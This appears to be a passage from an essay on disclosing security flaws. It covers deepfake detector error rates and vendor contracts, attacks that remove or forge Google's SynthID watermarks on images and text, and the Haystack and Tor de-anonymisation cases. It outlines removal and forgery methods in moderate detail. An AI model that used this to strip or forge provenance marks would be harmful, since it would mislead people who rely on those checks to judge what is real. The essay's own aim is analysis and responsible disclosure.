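Hive's AUC on the difficult images was 0.90, so its scores separated real from fake fairly well. But the standard threshold of 0.5 was too high for these images, and a customer who looked only at the verdict would have accepted about seven in ten fakes. The false positive figures are much less certain, because a detector that wrongly flags one in ten genuine images would still classify 21 of them correctly about 11% of the time.

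Video was harder for the tools, and Hive passed 66% of the fake political videos as real. Because 81.5% of the videos were fake, calling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three tools. The commentary by Lin and colleagues describes Hive's 66% as real videos mistaken for fakes, but their figures show the opposite. A newsroom that relied on the commentary would worry about the wrong error. Hive could have pointed out the mistake if it had seen a draft, which is a good reason to show a company its results even when there is no flaw to repair.

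Recent evidence about deliberate evasion is more limited. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) used more than 500,000 fake images and found that fewer than half the detectors had an AUC above 0.6. Compressing or enhancing the images could make the results significantly worse. Lin and colleagues found that such processing made little difference to most academic detectors, perhaps because social media sites had already compressed the files. Judging by the 2020 results, a forger who calculates changes to fool a particular detector would probably worsen its results much more than compression or enhancement would.

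People can't easily rely on their own eyes instead of a detector. According to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), even Farid has begun to doubt his ability to spot deepfakes.

### Open detectors help both sides

Anyone can download an open detector to check its maker's claims or improve it. Chandra and colleagues retrained one open image detector on part of their collection, but it ended up labelling everything fake and was only 63% accurate. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned the same approach better and reached 81%, almost level with the best commercial product.

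A forger can download the detector too, and practise against it as often as he likes without anyone noticing. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) describe the problem this creates: the more people can use a detector, the easier it becomes to get around. They had consulted ten people from newsrooms, technology companies and human rights work. They distinguish five levels of exposure, from most to least:

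- The developer publishes the trained detector.
- Anyone can submit as many files as they like to a detector that the developer hosts.
- The developer describes the design but keeps the trained network.
- Only approved users can submit files.
- One organisation uses the detector privately and tells nobody about it.

Even a privately used detector reveals some information if a platform acts on its results. If a video gets a warning label within minutes, the forger can change it slightly and upload it again. A platform reveals less if it waits before acting or only counts fakes in total. Secrecy also doesn't make a detector better at spotting unfamiliar fakes. In a Facebook competition, the entry that ranked first on fakes made for the contest was about 83% accurate there and 57% accurate on material from real users.

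Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a middle course in which a few trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, on media that could affect millions of people. Civil society groups would vet journalists and others for limited access to weaker versions, and could refer the most serious cases to those organisations.

They also criticise researchers who, believing that secrecy is no defence, publish ways around a detector that nobody can fix. They point out that fraud prevention often depends on a period of secrecy. Carlini and Farid also reject secrecy as a defence, and wrote that a defence is only interesting if it works against someone who knows it is there. Their results give each side some support. Hiding the detector from the attackers raised its AUC from 0.0005 to 0.22, which was still worse than guessing. But the attackers were experts who trained their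 own detector on a very large collection of images. A propagandist who works with consumer apps couldn't have done that, and would have to wait for someone to turn the attack into a program.

Companies can also watch for people who use their detectors to practise evading them. When a reader asked about this in Reality Defender's *Launch HN*, a 2025 discussion of its free plan, the company answered that it sees who signs up and notices abnormal traffic. This should catch someone who submits thousands of variations of one video, but it is less likely to catch someone who needs only ten tries.

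### Closed detectors and their contracts

Customers of a closed detector can't inspect it and may not be allowed to test it. Reality Defender's *General Terms of Use* (2025) forbid customers to use the service "to perform or disclose any benchmarking or performance testing data". They also treat non-public information about its performance as confidential and require the company's written approval for public statements about it.

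Hive's *Terms of Use* (2025) forbid customers from disclosing the service's output without written permission. Read literally, the ban applies to a newsroom that prints a score, unless it has negotiated a different contract. The same document advises customers to "refrain from relying on Hive Services".

Such contracts have limited what the public learns. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from companies that included Hive and Reality Defender, but withheld the names from the results "to comply with contractual agreements". A newsroom could learn that the best image detector missed 29% of fakes, but not whether it was paying for that detector or a worse one. The terms haven't stopped all named tests, since the Purdue and VendorBench results name both companies. But a careful researcher, or a university's lawyers, might decide not to risk one.

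Companies can still publicise the results they like. Hive's *Government Agencies* page, which is aimed at public-sector buyers, quotes a 2024 study's description of Hive as "the clear winner". Neither Hive nor Reality Defender appears to have replied publicly to the less favourable results from 2025 and 2026.

Journalists who can't afford a detector may get one in return for publicity. Resemble AI's *Press Access Terms & Conditions* offer a news outlet better access if it approves a case study that Resemble drafts, with a quote the company can use in its marketing. Unlimited access requires a credit on published work. An editor who has recommended a product will find it awkward to report that it failed.

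### What WITNESS has found

In 2023, WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* describes. These users don't need their own copy of a detector, and the experts can tell them how far to trust a result. This is close to the vetted access that Leibowicz and colleagues proposed, but expert review takes time. Carlini and Farid noted that a post on Twitter gets most of its attention within hours, so the experts' answer may come after most people have seen the fake.

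The cases have also shown where the tools fail. According to WITNESS (2025), detectors do well when one person speaks to the camera with clear sound, but much of what circulates is poor footage, has several layers of editing or uses a language that the tool handles badly. Chandra and colleagues found that, even after retraining, open audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English. With background music, accuracy was 18% lower and the detectors missed 26% more fakes.

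Publishing a weakness like the effect of music on detectors could in principle help forgers. But many forgers already add music, and a fact-checker who knows about the weakness can be suspicious of a "genuine" verdict on a clip that contains it.

WITNESS wants people who work under these conditions to help decide how to judge detectors. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, WITNESS (2025) argued that standards should not come from technical developers alone. It also advises against relying on a detector by itself. Writing for WITNESS, anlen (2024) describes detection as one part of verification, which might also include finding the original file or another recording of the same event.

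Limiting access to detectors hurts some people more than others. Leibowicz and colleagues warned that journalists in poorer countries might end up with almost no access to good detectors, though they thought that unrestricted release could leave everyone with useless ones. WITNESS calls the existing difference in access a "detection equity gap". If contracts also keep test results from the public, a small newsroom without the best detector can't find out how poorly its own performs.

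### What an update can repair

When a company hosts its detector, one update reaches every customer at once and, unlike a new version of Glaze, also improves detection of files already in circulation. Coordinated disclosure is therefore useful. A researcher who finds a way to fool a hosted detector can send the company examples, give it time to retrain the detector, and test the new version before publishing. That test needs new files, since the company may have trained on the ones it received.

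Retraining can help a lot. After Chandra and colleagues retrained open detectors on part of their collection, the best video detector's AUC on the rest rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and the best audio detector's from 0.58 to 0.92. Some developers now design systems for constant change, such as the one presented in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

But detectors only get repaired if someone keeps maintaining them. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors from a US defence research programme that had ended. One of them labelled more than 99% of the fake political images as real, and the researchers suggest that a lack of updates was part of the reason. Downloaded copies of open detectors may also stay out of date.

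An update may also fix only the attack that the company knows about. Carlini and Farid suspected that every detector based on a neural network shares the underlying weakness, and doubted that training on altered fakes would make detectors much more robust. A forger could then calculate new changes that fool the updated version. Customers need to know about this weakness even if the company has blocked the original attack, because otherwise they may take the update as proof that the detector is safe.

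Delaying publication makes less sense when a test shows only that a detector misses many ordinary fakes. A forger can already find that out by posting a fake and seeing whether it stays up. A woman asking a platform to remove a fake video of her can't test the detector that way, and she may need the published error rate to challenge a verdict that the video is real.

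## SynthID and the removal and forgery of AI watermarks

Detecting a watermark is easier than detecting a deepfake, as long as nobody has tampered with the watermark. In April 2026 a developer published code that he said could strip Google's watermark, SynthID, from images or add it to them. Google denied that the tool could reliably remove the watermark, and neither side published a test that settled the question.

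### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID uses two neural networks, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image*. The encoder takes a finished picture and changes its pixels slightly. The change resembles a protective perturbation, except that its purpose is to help the second network, the decoder, recognise the picture later. The detector reports a mark if

D( T( E(x, m) ) ) > τ

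where x is the original picture, m is a short hidden message, E is the encoder, T is whatever happens to the picture after it leaves the generator, D is the decoder's score and τ is the threshold. The message can record, for example, which of Google's partner companies made the picture.

Social media sites compress, crop and resize pictures, so Google trains both networks to handle such changes. In Google's tests of the version it offers to partners, the detector recognised 99.72% of marked pictures under worst-case changes, at a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a thousand. The next best method recognised 83.37%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

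An update to the decoder also works on pictures already in circulation, as with other hosted detectors. A better encoder, like a new version of Glaze, helps only with new pictures.

### Removal and forgery

Removing a watermark lets AI content pass as real, which mostly puts people back where they would be if watermarks didn't exist. A woman trying to show that a sexual video of her is fake loses a quick way to prove it. She is worse off than she would be without watermarks only if people take the missing mark as a sign that the video is real.

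Forgery means putting a valid watermark into a picture that never had one, so that real content looks AI-made. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, describes several ways to forge research watermarks, one of which needs only one watermarked picture to copy from.

A forged mark can do a lot of damage because people have good reason to trust a positive result. Suppose half the pictures in dispute are AI-made, and 30% of those carry a readable mark. A picture without a mark still has a 41% chance of being AI-made, so the lack of a mark is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine. If the detector wrongly flags only one genuine picture in a thousand, a picture with a mark has a more than 99% chance of being AI-made. But if people forged marks on one in ten of the genuine pictures, that chance would fall to 75%.

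A bystander might photograph a police officer beating a prisoner. The police could add an AI watermark to a copy of the photo, circulate it and invite reporters to check it. She could show the reporters her unmarked original, but that would do little to clear her, because most AI-made pictures in this example have no readable watermark either. A record attached by the camera might help her more. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* notes that Google's Pixel 10 phones store details of how they processed each photo, using an industry standard called C2PA. She would need to own such a phone and to have kept the original file.

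Someone who wants to discredit a photo may not need to attack the watermark. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that a detected mark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the file. An authentic photo that someone has retouched with Google's AI can therefore carry a valid mark. Google's public detector shows which segments of a video or audio file are marked, but for a still image it reports only whether there is a mark.

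To prevent forgery, Gowal and colleagues at Google trained the encoder to tie each mark to the content of its picture, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. They also suggest keeping a compact fingerprint of each picture Google's models produce and accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. This could expose a forged mark, but it gets more expensive and more prone to false matches as the collection grows. It also wouldn't help with the retouched photo, because Google's AI did produce that version.

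### Aloshdenny's claim

Weatherbed reports in The Verge article *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that the developer, known as Aloshdenny, had Google's Gemini generate about 200 plain black or white images. A plain image has no content to hide a mark, so averaging many of them should bring out any pattern they share. His program looks for that pattern in other pictures and weakens it. He published the code and an account of his method, which he said could also be used to insert the mark.

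Aloshdenny conceded that he couldn't delete the mark entirely and could at best "confuse the decoder enough that it gives up". Google's spokesperson, Myriam Khan, replied: "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Both statements can be true. A tool that fooled the detector half the time would not remove marks systematically, but would be very useful to someone with bad intentions who could check the result and try again with another picture.

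Weatherbed had not tried the tool. She concluded that nobody seemed to have reverse-engineered SynthID well enough for unskilled people to download a program and remove or add the mark.

Programmers on the forum Hacker News were harsher. Several said that the tool measured its success with its own detector instead of Google's, and one counted only 88 test images. The comments are anonymous, but if they are right, the developer showed only that his program could weaken the pattern he had found, not that Google's detector relied on it. Another commenter reported finding no recognisable mark in plain black and white images made with Gemini's image model in February. That would fit a remark by Gowal and colleagues that Google can choose not to watermark nearly uniform images. But Weatherbed's article reproduces the coloured pattern that Aloshdenny extracted from a black image, so he apparently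 found something.

There is even less evidence for insertion. Khan's quoted statement addressed only removal, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of either claim on Google's own detector. Anyone could have run such a test at the time by uploading a picture to the Gemini app and asking whether it carried the mark.

Weatherbed does not report that Aloshdenny told Google before publishing. If marks share a pattern that others can extract, Google can't remove it from existing pictures, but with advance notice it might have trained the decoder to recognise weakened marks before the code came out.

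The Hacker News commenters also disagreed about whether he should have published. One argued that attackers would find the method anyway, and that keeping it secret would leave everyone else unaware of it. Another objected to him calling the project research while distributing an easily installed program with adjustable strength. The second commenter had a point, because the written analysis would have been enough to warn people and let experts check the claim, while the program, if it worked, mainly saved misusers from writing their own.

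### Tests on Google's detector

In May Google still said that none of the known ways around SynthID worked, according to Ars Technica. Better evidence came in August. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine removal methods on 20 marked pictures and used Gemini to check for the mark afterward. The nine included two of the paper's own methods but not Aloshdenny's. Eight of the nine removed the mark from every picture.

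The table shows four of the methods. The second column gives the average share of the hidden message that survived across eight watermarks from academic research, where 50% is no better than guessing. The last column gives the researchers' combined score for picture quality in the SynthID test, where higher is better.

| Method | Message still readable, research watermarks | SynthID removed | Picture quality |
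|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding with a simple compression network | 80% | 0 of 20 | 4.07 |
| Rebuilding with an image generator | 79% | 20 of 20 | 3.66 |
| UnMarker | 92% | 20 of 20 | 2.86 |
| MarkNull | 53% | 20 of 20 | 3.87 |

The first row matches Google's account. Gowal and colleagues had made sure that SynthID could survive rebuilding by weak models of this kind, and it did. Most of the methods that succeeded use a more capable image generator, similar to the general models that strip protective perturbations.

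Twenty pictures is a small sample, and all of them came from one older Google generator, Imagen 3. Still, a method with a true success rate below 86% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding on all 20. The results also can't be explained by Gemini failing to read watermarks, because it found every one after the simplest method was applied.

These results don't contradict Google's figure of 99.72%, which describes how well the mark survives ordinary changes such as compression, not deliberate attempts to remove it. They are harder to reconcile with Google's stated goal of making attacks computationally infeasible at scale for attackers without inside access, since the faster of Cao's two methods took half a second per picture.

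UnMarker, which University of Waterloo researchers presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, had already cast doubt on watermarks in general. It disturbs a picture's frequencies, the mix of coarse and fine variation where many watermarks are embedded, so an attacker doesn't need to know how a particular mark works. The university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* calls it the first practical and universal removal tool. In Cao and colleagues' table, most of the message in the research watermarks survived UnMarker, so "universal" looks too strong, although they had a rival method to promote. UnMarker also took more than 700 seconds per picture and produced the second-worst image quality of the nine methods tested against SynthID.

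For someone deciding whether to trust watermarks, the two academic papers are more useful than Aloshdenny's release. Cao and colleagues tried several methods on the same pictures, including one that failed, and used the same detector as the public. Their result would matter even if Google were entirely right about Aloshdenny's tool.

### The watermark for text

Google also has a version of SynthID for text, which it released as open source in October 2024, so outsiders can study exactly how it works.

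A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, choosing among several that would fit. SynthID-Text draws a number of candidates and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, a secret key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate, and the higher score wins. The overall winner goes into the text. Someone with the key can later recompute the scores:

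mean score = sum of the chosen words' scores over all rounds / (number of words × number of rounds)

Ordinary text should average about 0.5, while marked text scores higher because the tournament favoured high-scoring words. The method needs a choice of words. techyes (2024) reports that it works poorly on short texts, factual answers, and rewritten or translated text. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that pictures contain a lot of noise that people can't see, whereas readers notice almost any change to a sentence.

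*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a paper by Omidi, Dong and Wang for the 2026 ICLR conference, describes a flaw in the scoring. Each round leaves less variety among the remaining candidates, so later rounds add less signal. If the first ten rounds average 0.56 and the next ten average 0.50, the average over all 20 is 0.53, which is harder to tell from the score of ordinary text. The researchers proved that the mean score is inherently vulnerable to added rounds, and designed an attack that exploits this without access to the system's inner workings. They reported that the attack completely broke the watermark, and released their code.

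Publishing this result probably did little to help misusers, because they could already weaken the watermark by having another program rewrite the text. People who build or rely on detectors gained more. They learned that this scoring method is unsafe, and they can verify the result without Google by checking the proof and running the code.

### Why a capable editor can remove a mark

Computer scientists have a more general argument that no watermark can withstand every attempt at removal. Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues gave it its best-known form in 2023, in *Watermarks in the Sand*. Suppose an attacker has a marked picture of a dog on a beach. He makes a small random edit, keeps it if the picture is still as good, and repeats this many times. Eventually he has a picture that could equally well have come from any other good picture of a dog on a beach. At that point almost nothing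 connects it to the marked one, so

probability that the detector flags it ≤ false positive rate + ε

where ε is small if the attacker has made enough edits. The detector's maker has to keep the false positive rate low to avoid flagging genuine pictures, so the edited picture will usually pass.

The argument depends on three assumptions: the attacker can tell whether an edited picture is still good enough, the editing tool produces acceptable changes often enough, and a long chain of these changes can reach nearly every acceptable picture. These assumptions become more plausible as image models improve, because judging a picture and making small changes to it are easier than creating a good one from scratch.

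The result has limits. A forger who wants any convincing picture of a dog on a beach can accept whatever image the edits produce. Someone spreading a fake photo of a particular politician at a particular meeting has to preserve the face, the room and the other guests, which leaves much less freedom to change the marked original. The argument also includes no estimate of how long removal takes. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim instead to make attacks difficult and expensive.

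A successful removal attack doesn't show that anyone can forge a watermark. Altering a picture until its mark is undetectable removes the evidence of where it came from, but forging a mark on a genuine photo requires some way to produce one that the detector will accept. A company might therefore be able to prevent most forgery even if it can't prevent removal. Making the encoder widely available could be risky, though. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that running an encoder over an already watermarked picture can erase or overwhelm the first mark, allowing whoever marked the picture last to claim it.

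Researchers disagree about whether watermarks that can be broken are still worth using. In TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, the computer scientist Tom Goldstein says "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things", because it still catches less skilled fakers. Soheil Feizi, whose team tested the watermarks, doubts that they are a good use of a company's resources.

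### More companies, and a legal duty

SynthID had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. A year later it had marked more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). In May 2026 Google announced that OpenAI would add SynthID to its generated images, and that Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs would also adopt it. InfoQ (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to combine it with C2PA records. A C2PA record can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is easily lost when someone copies or re-saves a file. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported in October that support for Apple was coming.

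Wide adoption makes a single check more useful but a successful attack more valuable. If the partners' versions of SynthID resemble each other, a removal method developed for one may work on the rest. Partners may also hold the same pictures with and without the watermark, and Gowal and colleagues warn that such pairs make attacks much simpler.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format, as Indicator explains. Goedecke writes that the output must be "detectable as artificially generated" and that the duty becomes enforceable in August 2026. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) announced on 24 July that Google would sign the accompanying code on the transparency of AI-generated content. These rules will probably make marks much more common, but they can't guarantee a mark on pictures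 from an open model that someone has modified at home.

Goedecke also expects that companies will have to offer free checks to everyone in the EU. That would make it harder to keep a detector closed, even though frequent checks help attackers practise. Ars Technica gave this risk as the reason Google offered no public programming interface in May.

### What to tell people during a dispute

Google opened its detector to everyone in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Users must sign in, can check only a limited number of files a day and may not automate bulk checks. These limits hinder attackers who want to try thousands of variations as well as independent researchers who want to measure error rates.

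However, a dispute like the one over Aloshdenny's tool doesn't need thousands of checks. Google could have run the tool on 100 marked pictures and published how many its detector still recognised. If the detector had found the mark in all 100, people could have been fairly confident that the tool's success rate on similar pictures was below 3%. Aloshdenny could have tested a few dozen pictures in Gemini. Google gave no such figure in its denial, so readers had to decide whether to believe a company with a product to defend or an anonymous developer who had not shown a test on the real detector.

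Until someone publishes a test, an honest notice to users would say that a developer claims to have weakened and inserted the mark, that he has not demonstrated this on Google's detector, and that Google denies the tool can reliably remove the mark but has given no results. It should also tell users that a missing mark never proves a picture is real, whoever is right about the tool. Rijo reports that Google's current guidance already warns that marks can be missed, that false positives are possible but very rare, and that no signal is completely robust.

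Because someone could forge a watermark, people should check a positive result further when anyone has a motive to discredit the picture. Simons tells readers that a mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, which is reasonable when nobody has such a motive. But an editor deciding whether to drop a photo of police violence should ask for the original and find out whether AI created the scene or only retouched the file. In serious cases, Google could help by checking its own records, if it keeps them.

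A company can also disclose weaknesses before an outsider finds them. *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated* (Montti, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic explained how people could defeat its own text watermark. A teacher who reads the explanation knows that a missing watermark doesn't prove the student wrote the essay.

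## Haystack and Tor: tools for people at risk from governments

In the failures described so far, people mostly lose money, work or credibility. If a tool that hides someone from a government fails, that person can be arrested. Users faced that danger in two older cases, which involved ordinary software instead of AI.

### How Haystack reached Iran

Austin Heap, a San Francisco programmer, started Haystack after Iran's disputed 2009 election to let Iranians open banned websites through connections disguised as harmless traffic. Haystack's makers called this disguise "exceptionally difficult to detect", according to CBS News' *Anti-Censorship Tool for Iranians Withdrawn, Security Flaws Cited*. Reporters were enthusiastic, and On the Media, an American radio programme, had itself praised Heap. He had cited a US government waiver to distribute Haystack in Iran as a sign of its success, the show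 later noted, but the waiver was no evidence that Haystack was safe.

Danny O'Brien, an internet rights advocate, writes on his blog, Oblomovka, that he urged Heap in July 2009 to let independent experts audit Haystack. He kept pressing him privately for over a year and shared his doubts with other activists, but most of the sceptics felt they had too little evidence to speak out. On 2 September 2010 the writer Evgeny Morozov complained publicly that "one cannot download and examine their software", as VOA reports. Independent experts examined the program within two weeks.

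### A public warning

On Friday 10 September Jacob Appelbaum, a developer who worked on the anonymity tool Tor, told O'Brien about security problems he had deduced in Haystack. O'Brien put him in touch with Heap and with Haystack's lead developer, Daniel Colascione. Heap said that until the team had solved the problems he would shut down Haystack's central servers, which should have disabled every copy of the program.

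Appelbaum then got hold of a copy. In *Haystack redux*, Appelbaum (2010) says that he and several others needed only an afternoon to find the flaws. On Sunday evening he showed O'Brien that his copy still worked through Heap's servers. O'Brien phoned Heap, who insisted that this was impossible while O'Brien watched Appelbaum do it.

If Heap couldn't block unofficial copies, he probably didn't know who was using them either. Heap told Waters (2010), a Financial Times reporter, that only "a few dozen" people in Iran had used the test version and that all of them knew the risks. But Potkin Azarmehr, an Iranian dissident in London, said Heap had told him in March that 5,000 people were on the network. Azarmehr had forwarded the program to five people in Iran without knowing that it was a test version or might be dangerous. None of them could get it to work.

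A private message to the official testers would not have reached people like these, so O'Brien and others decided to go public on Monday. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told people to "stop using all versions" of the software immediately (EFF, 2010). Haystack's own website carried a request that anyone with a copy "please refrain from using it", according to Daily News Egypt's *Developer withdraws anti-Web censorship tool for Iranians*. By Tuesday, Colascione and the project's advisory board had resigned.

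### What the experts held back

The experts told the public what could happen to users but withheld most of the technical details. Appelbaum told Waters that the first thing Haystack did was "tell everyone you are using Haystack". He told On the Media that Haystack's mistakes might let the Iranian government find everyone who had ever used it. O'Brien added that some attacks would work even with the servers off, but said readers would have to take his word for it.

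They held back because most of the flaws had no easy fix. Appelbaum called it the worst disclosure problem he had ever faced. He usually worried that a large company might sue him for telling its users the facts, but here telling them would harm the users themselves.

O'Brien was less sure how much danger Haystack's users were in. He knew of no evidence that Iran had pursued people for using similar tools, and he thought the typical user was a curious young person who wanted to reach Facebook. But Haystack's makers had promoted it as software for the opposition Green Movement, which might have given the government more reason to attack it.

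Keeping the details secret could probably only delay an attack. Copies of Haystack were already circulating, and a state agency could have examined one just as Appelbaum did. But the delay gave the warning time to spread before anyone could follow published instructions.

The warning was useful without the details because people could act on it at once. Someone who stopped running Haystack stopped sending the traffic that gave her away, whereas an artist who stops using Glaze can't take back the paintings that others have downloaded. Haystack users might also have had other tools. In its lessons from the affair, EFF recommended Tor, virtual private networks and encrypted Gmail for certain purposes, though a commenter on O'Brien's blog thought Tor was unusable in Iran because the censors blocked its servers. Some people who gave up Haystack may therefore have lost access to banned websites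 for a while, which is a real loss but a small one compared with prison.

The warning couldn't help people whose earlier use had already exposed them. If Appelbaum was right that Iran might be able to find every past user, deleting the program that day would still have left them at risk. These users had the most to gain from the experts' silence. These accounts contain no report of an arrest for using Haystack.

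### Whether anyone could check the warning

The experts withheld the details, so outsiders couldn't check whether they were right. O'Brien acknowledged the irony of asking the public to accept another incomplete explanation when he believed that Haystack had gone wrong because its makers never explained how it worked. Some of his readers questioned the critics' motives. One thought O'Brien had a grudge against Heap, and another suggested that Morozov might be someone's puppet. Appelbaum worked on Tor, which could also have looked like a reason for him to criticise a competing tool.

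Dissidents have good reason to be wary of unexplained warnings, because a government could spread an alarming rumour to make them abandon a tool that works. Commenters under a later Tor Project statement suspected intelligence agencies of doing this when people online called Tor "broken".

The best evidence for the Haystack warning came from Colascione, the lead developer. O'Brien had described the flaws to him on Sunday, and Colascione wrote in his resignation email that they were as bad as Appelbaum had said. He called the software's release "a catastrophe" and said the version that reached Iranians was a diagnostic tool he had never meant anyone to distribute. His admission was more convincing than a second critic's opinion would have been. Users who saw only the first notices didn't have it, but they could at least see an instruction on Haystack's own website to stop using the software.

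Other developers still learned little about what exactly had gone wrong. EFF advised them to specify which threats a tool protects against and to have security experts test it thoroughly before giving it to activists. This is good advice, but it wouldn't help a developer find the same flaw in another program.

### The attack on Tor's users

Tor is free software that hides who is communicating with whom. It sends traffic through a chain of relays, which are computers run by different people. Appelbaum told On the Media that the operator of the first relay can see who the user is but not where she is going, while the operator of the last can see where she is going but not who she is. Tor also supports hidden services, which are websites whose location is secret. Its users include dissidents, police officers and drug dealers.

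In early June 2014 the security conference Black Hat announced a talk on identifying Tor users cheaply. The speaker, Alexander Volynkin, worked at CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT's usual job was to make sure software makers heard about flaws in time to fix them. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, reconstructed the events in Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014). Tor's developers had heard about the research that spring and asked for details, but the researchers declined to give any. According to the published summary of the talk, they had already tried the attack on the live network.

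In late June the researchers gave Tor a few hints. These helped its developers discover, on 4 July, that a group of relays had been attacking users since the winter, and the developers removed the relays from the network. On 21 July Black Hat cancelled the talk. According to its *A Schedule Update* (2014), lawyers for the university and the institute had told the organisers that Volynkin would not be able to speak because the institute had not approved his material for public release.

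In *Cancelled black hat talk*, Roger Dingledine (2014), who led the Tor project, wrote that Tor had not asked for the talk to be cancelled. He said the researchers had informally shown his team some materials but never the slides. In a second message that day, he said he thought he understood the flaw, but that things would have gone more smoothly "if they'd opted to tell us everything". *How Tor's privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) describes the researchers as giving Tor no advance notice. They did give hints before the planned talk, but by then the attack had been running for about five months.

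Tor released a fix on 30 July and explained the attack in *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014), which Dingledine posted under his username. About 115 relays run by the attackers had joined the network on 30 January. When a user looked up a hidden service through one of them, that relay added a signal containing the service's name to the traffic. If her first relay also belonged to the attackers, it could read the signal and connect the name to her internet address. The attackers probably couldn't see which pages she opened or whether she visited the site.

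The attacking relays made up about 6.4% of the network's capacity for first relays. Tor's software kept a set of three first relays for each user. If it picked them independently and in proportion to capacity, the chance of having at least one that belonged to the attackers was

1 − (1 − 0.064)³ ≈ 18%

The software also replaced these relays from time to time, and one complete replacement would have raised the chance to about 33%. The attackers needed a second relay in the right place to identify a lookup, but they had many opportunities over five months. Tor's scanner had flagged the new relays when they joined, but the developers decided the group was too small to worry about.

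### How the experiment put people at risk

Tor told everyone who had run or used a hidden service between early February and 4 July to assume that the attack had affected them. It advised operators to consider moving their hidden services. It did not know what data the attackers had kept.

The signal also put users at risk from people other than the researchers, because any relay that received it could read it. An intelligence agency that had recorded the encrypted traffic might decode it years later. According to the advisory, if this was research, it was irresponsible because it "puts users at risk indefinitely into the future".

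The researchers could have learned whether the attack worked without attacking strangers for months. Dingledine pointed to Shadow, a program for testing attacks on Tor in a laboratory. The researchers could also have run their own hidden service, visited it and recorded only their own traffic. To estimate how many users an attacker could reach, they could have started from the relays' share of capacity, as in the calculation above. Attacking strangers may have made the estimate more precise, but it also exposed the people whose safety was in question. The tests of Glaze, by contrast, needed only copies of pictures, and those researchers had permission from the living artist whose work they showed.

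### What the university and the court said

Carnegie Mellon and the Defense Department, which funded the institute, did not comment on the talk's cancellation in 2014, according to iTnews' *Black Hat cancels talk on how to crack Tor*. The matter came up again in November 2015, when the journalist Joseph Cox drew attention to a defence motion in the case of Brian Farrell, whom prosecutors accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market that used Tor. According to Help Net Security's *Tor Project claims FBI paid university researchers $1m to unmask Tor users*, the motion cited a government letter about how investigators had identified Farrell.

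The Tor Project said in *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* that unnamed sources in the security community had told it the FBI paid Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million for the attack. It also said there was no sign yet of a warrant or of approval by the university's ethics board.

The university replied on 18 November, according to FCW's *CMU denies working for the FBI in targeting Tor users* (2015). It complained of "inaccurate media reports" and said that it obeyed lawful subpoenas and "receives no funding for its compliance". The Register's *Tor wars* (2015) noted that the statement implied, but did not confirm, that the university had handed over the Tor data under a subpoena. The university also did not explain why the researchers had collected the data, a question that Chris Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union raised in Threatpost's *Carnegie Mellon Says It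 Was Subpoenaed-And Not Paid-For Research On Breaking Tor*.

Judge Richard Jones wrote in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (2016) that the institute had identified Farrell's internet address while running computers on the Tor network for research funded by the Defense Department. Law enforcement then obtained the address with a subpoena. This supports the university's account of how the data reached investigators. The order leaves open whether the FBI made a payment, because Jones also mentioned contracts involving the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, without describing them.

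The judge held that Tor users had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses, because they had to reveal those addresses to strangers who ran relays. A subpoena was therefore enough to obtain the addresses once the researchers had recorded them. Even if the researchers intended to publish only statistics, they could still have ended up helping the police identify someone.

The Tor Project objected that the attack had swept up many users at once instead of targeting criminals, though some people will think the result was good because the case concerned the sale of heroin and cocaine. The relays recorded lookups in the same way whether a person was buying drugs or reading a banned newspaper. A dissident would have had to hope that the researchers deleted her address, that nobody stole their records and that no court her government could influence asked for them.

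### Publishing the details after a fix

Tor released its technical explanation together with the fix, while the experts who examined Haystack kept theirs private. The difference is reasonable because Tor's developers could close the flaw they described. The explanation also let users investigate for themselves, which a bare warning would not have done. Several people asked under the advisory how to tell whether they had used one of the attacking relays, and Dingledine explained how to look for recent ones in Tor's files. Another commenter linked to a list of 116 relays for comparison.

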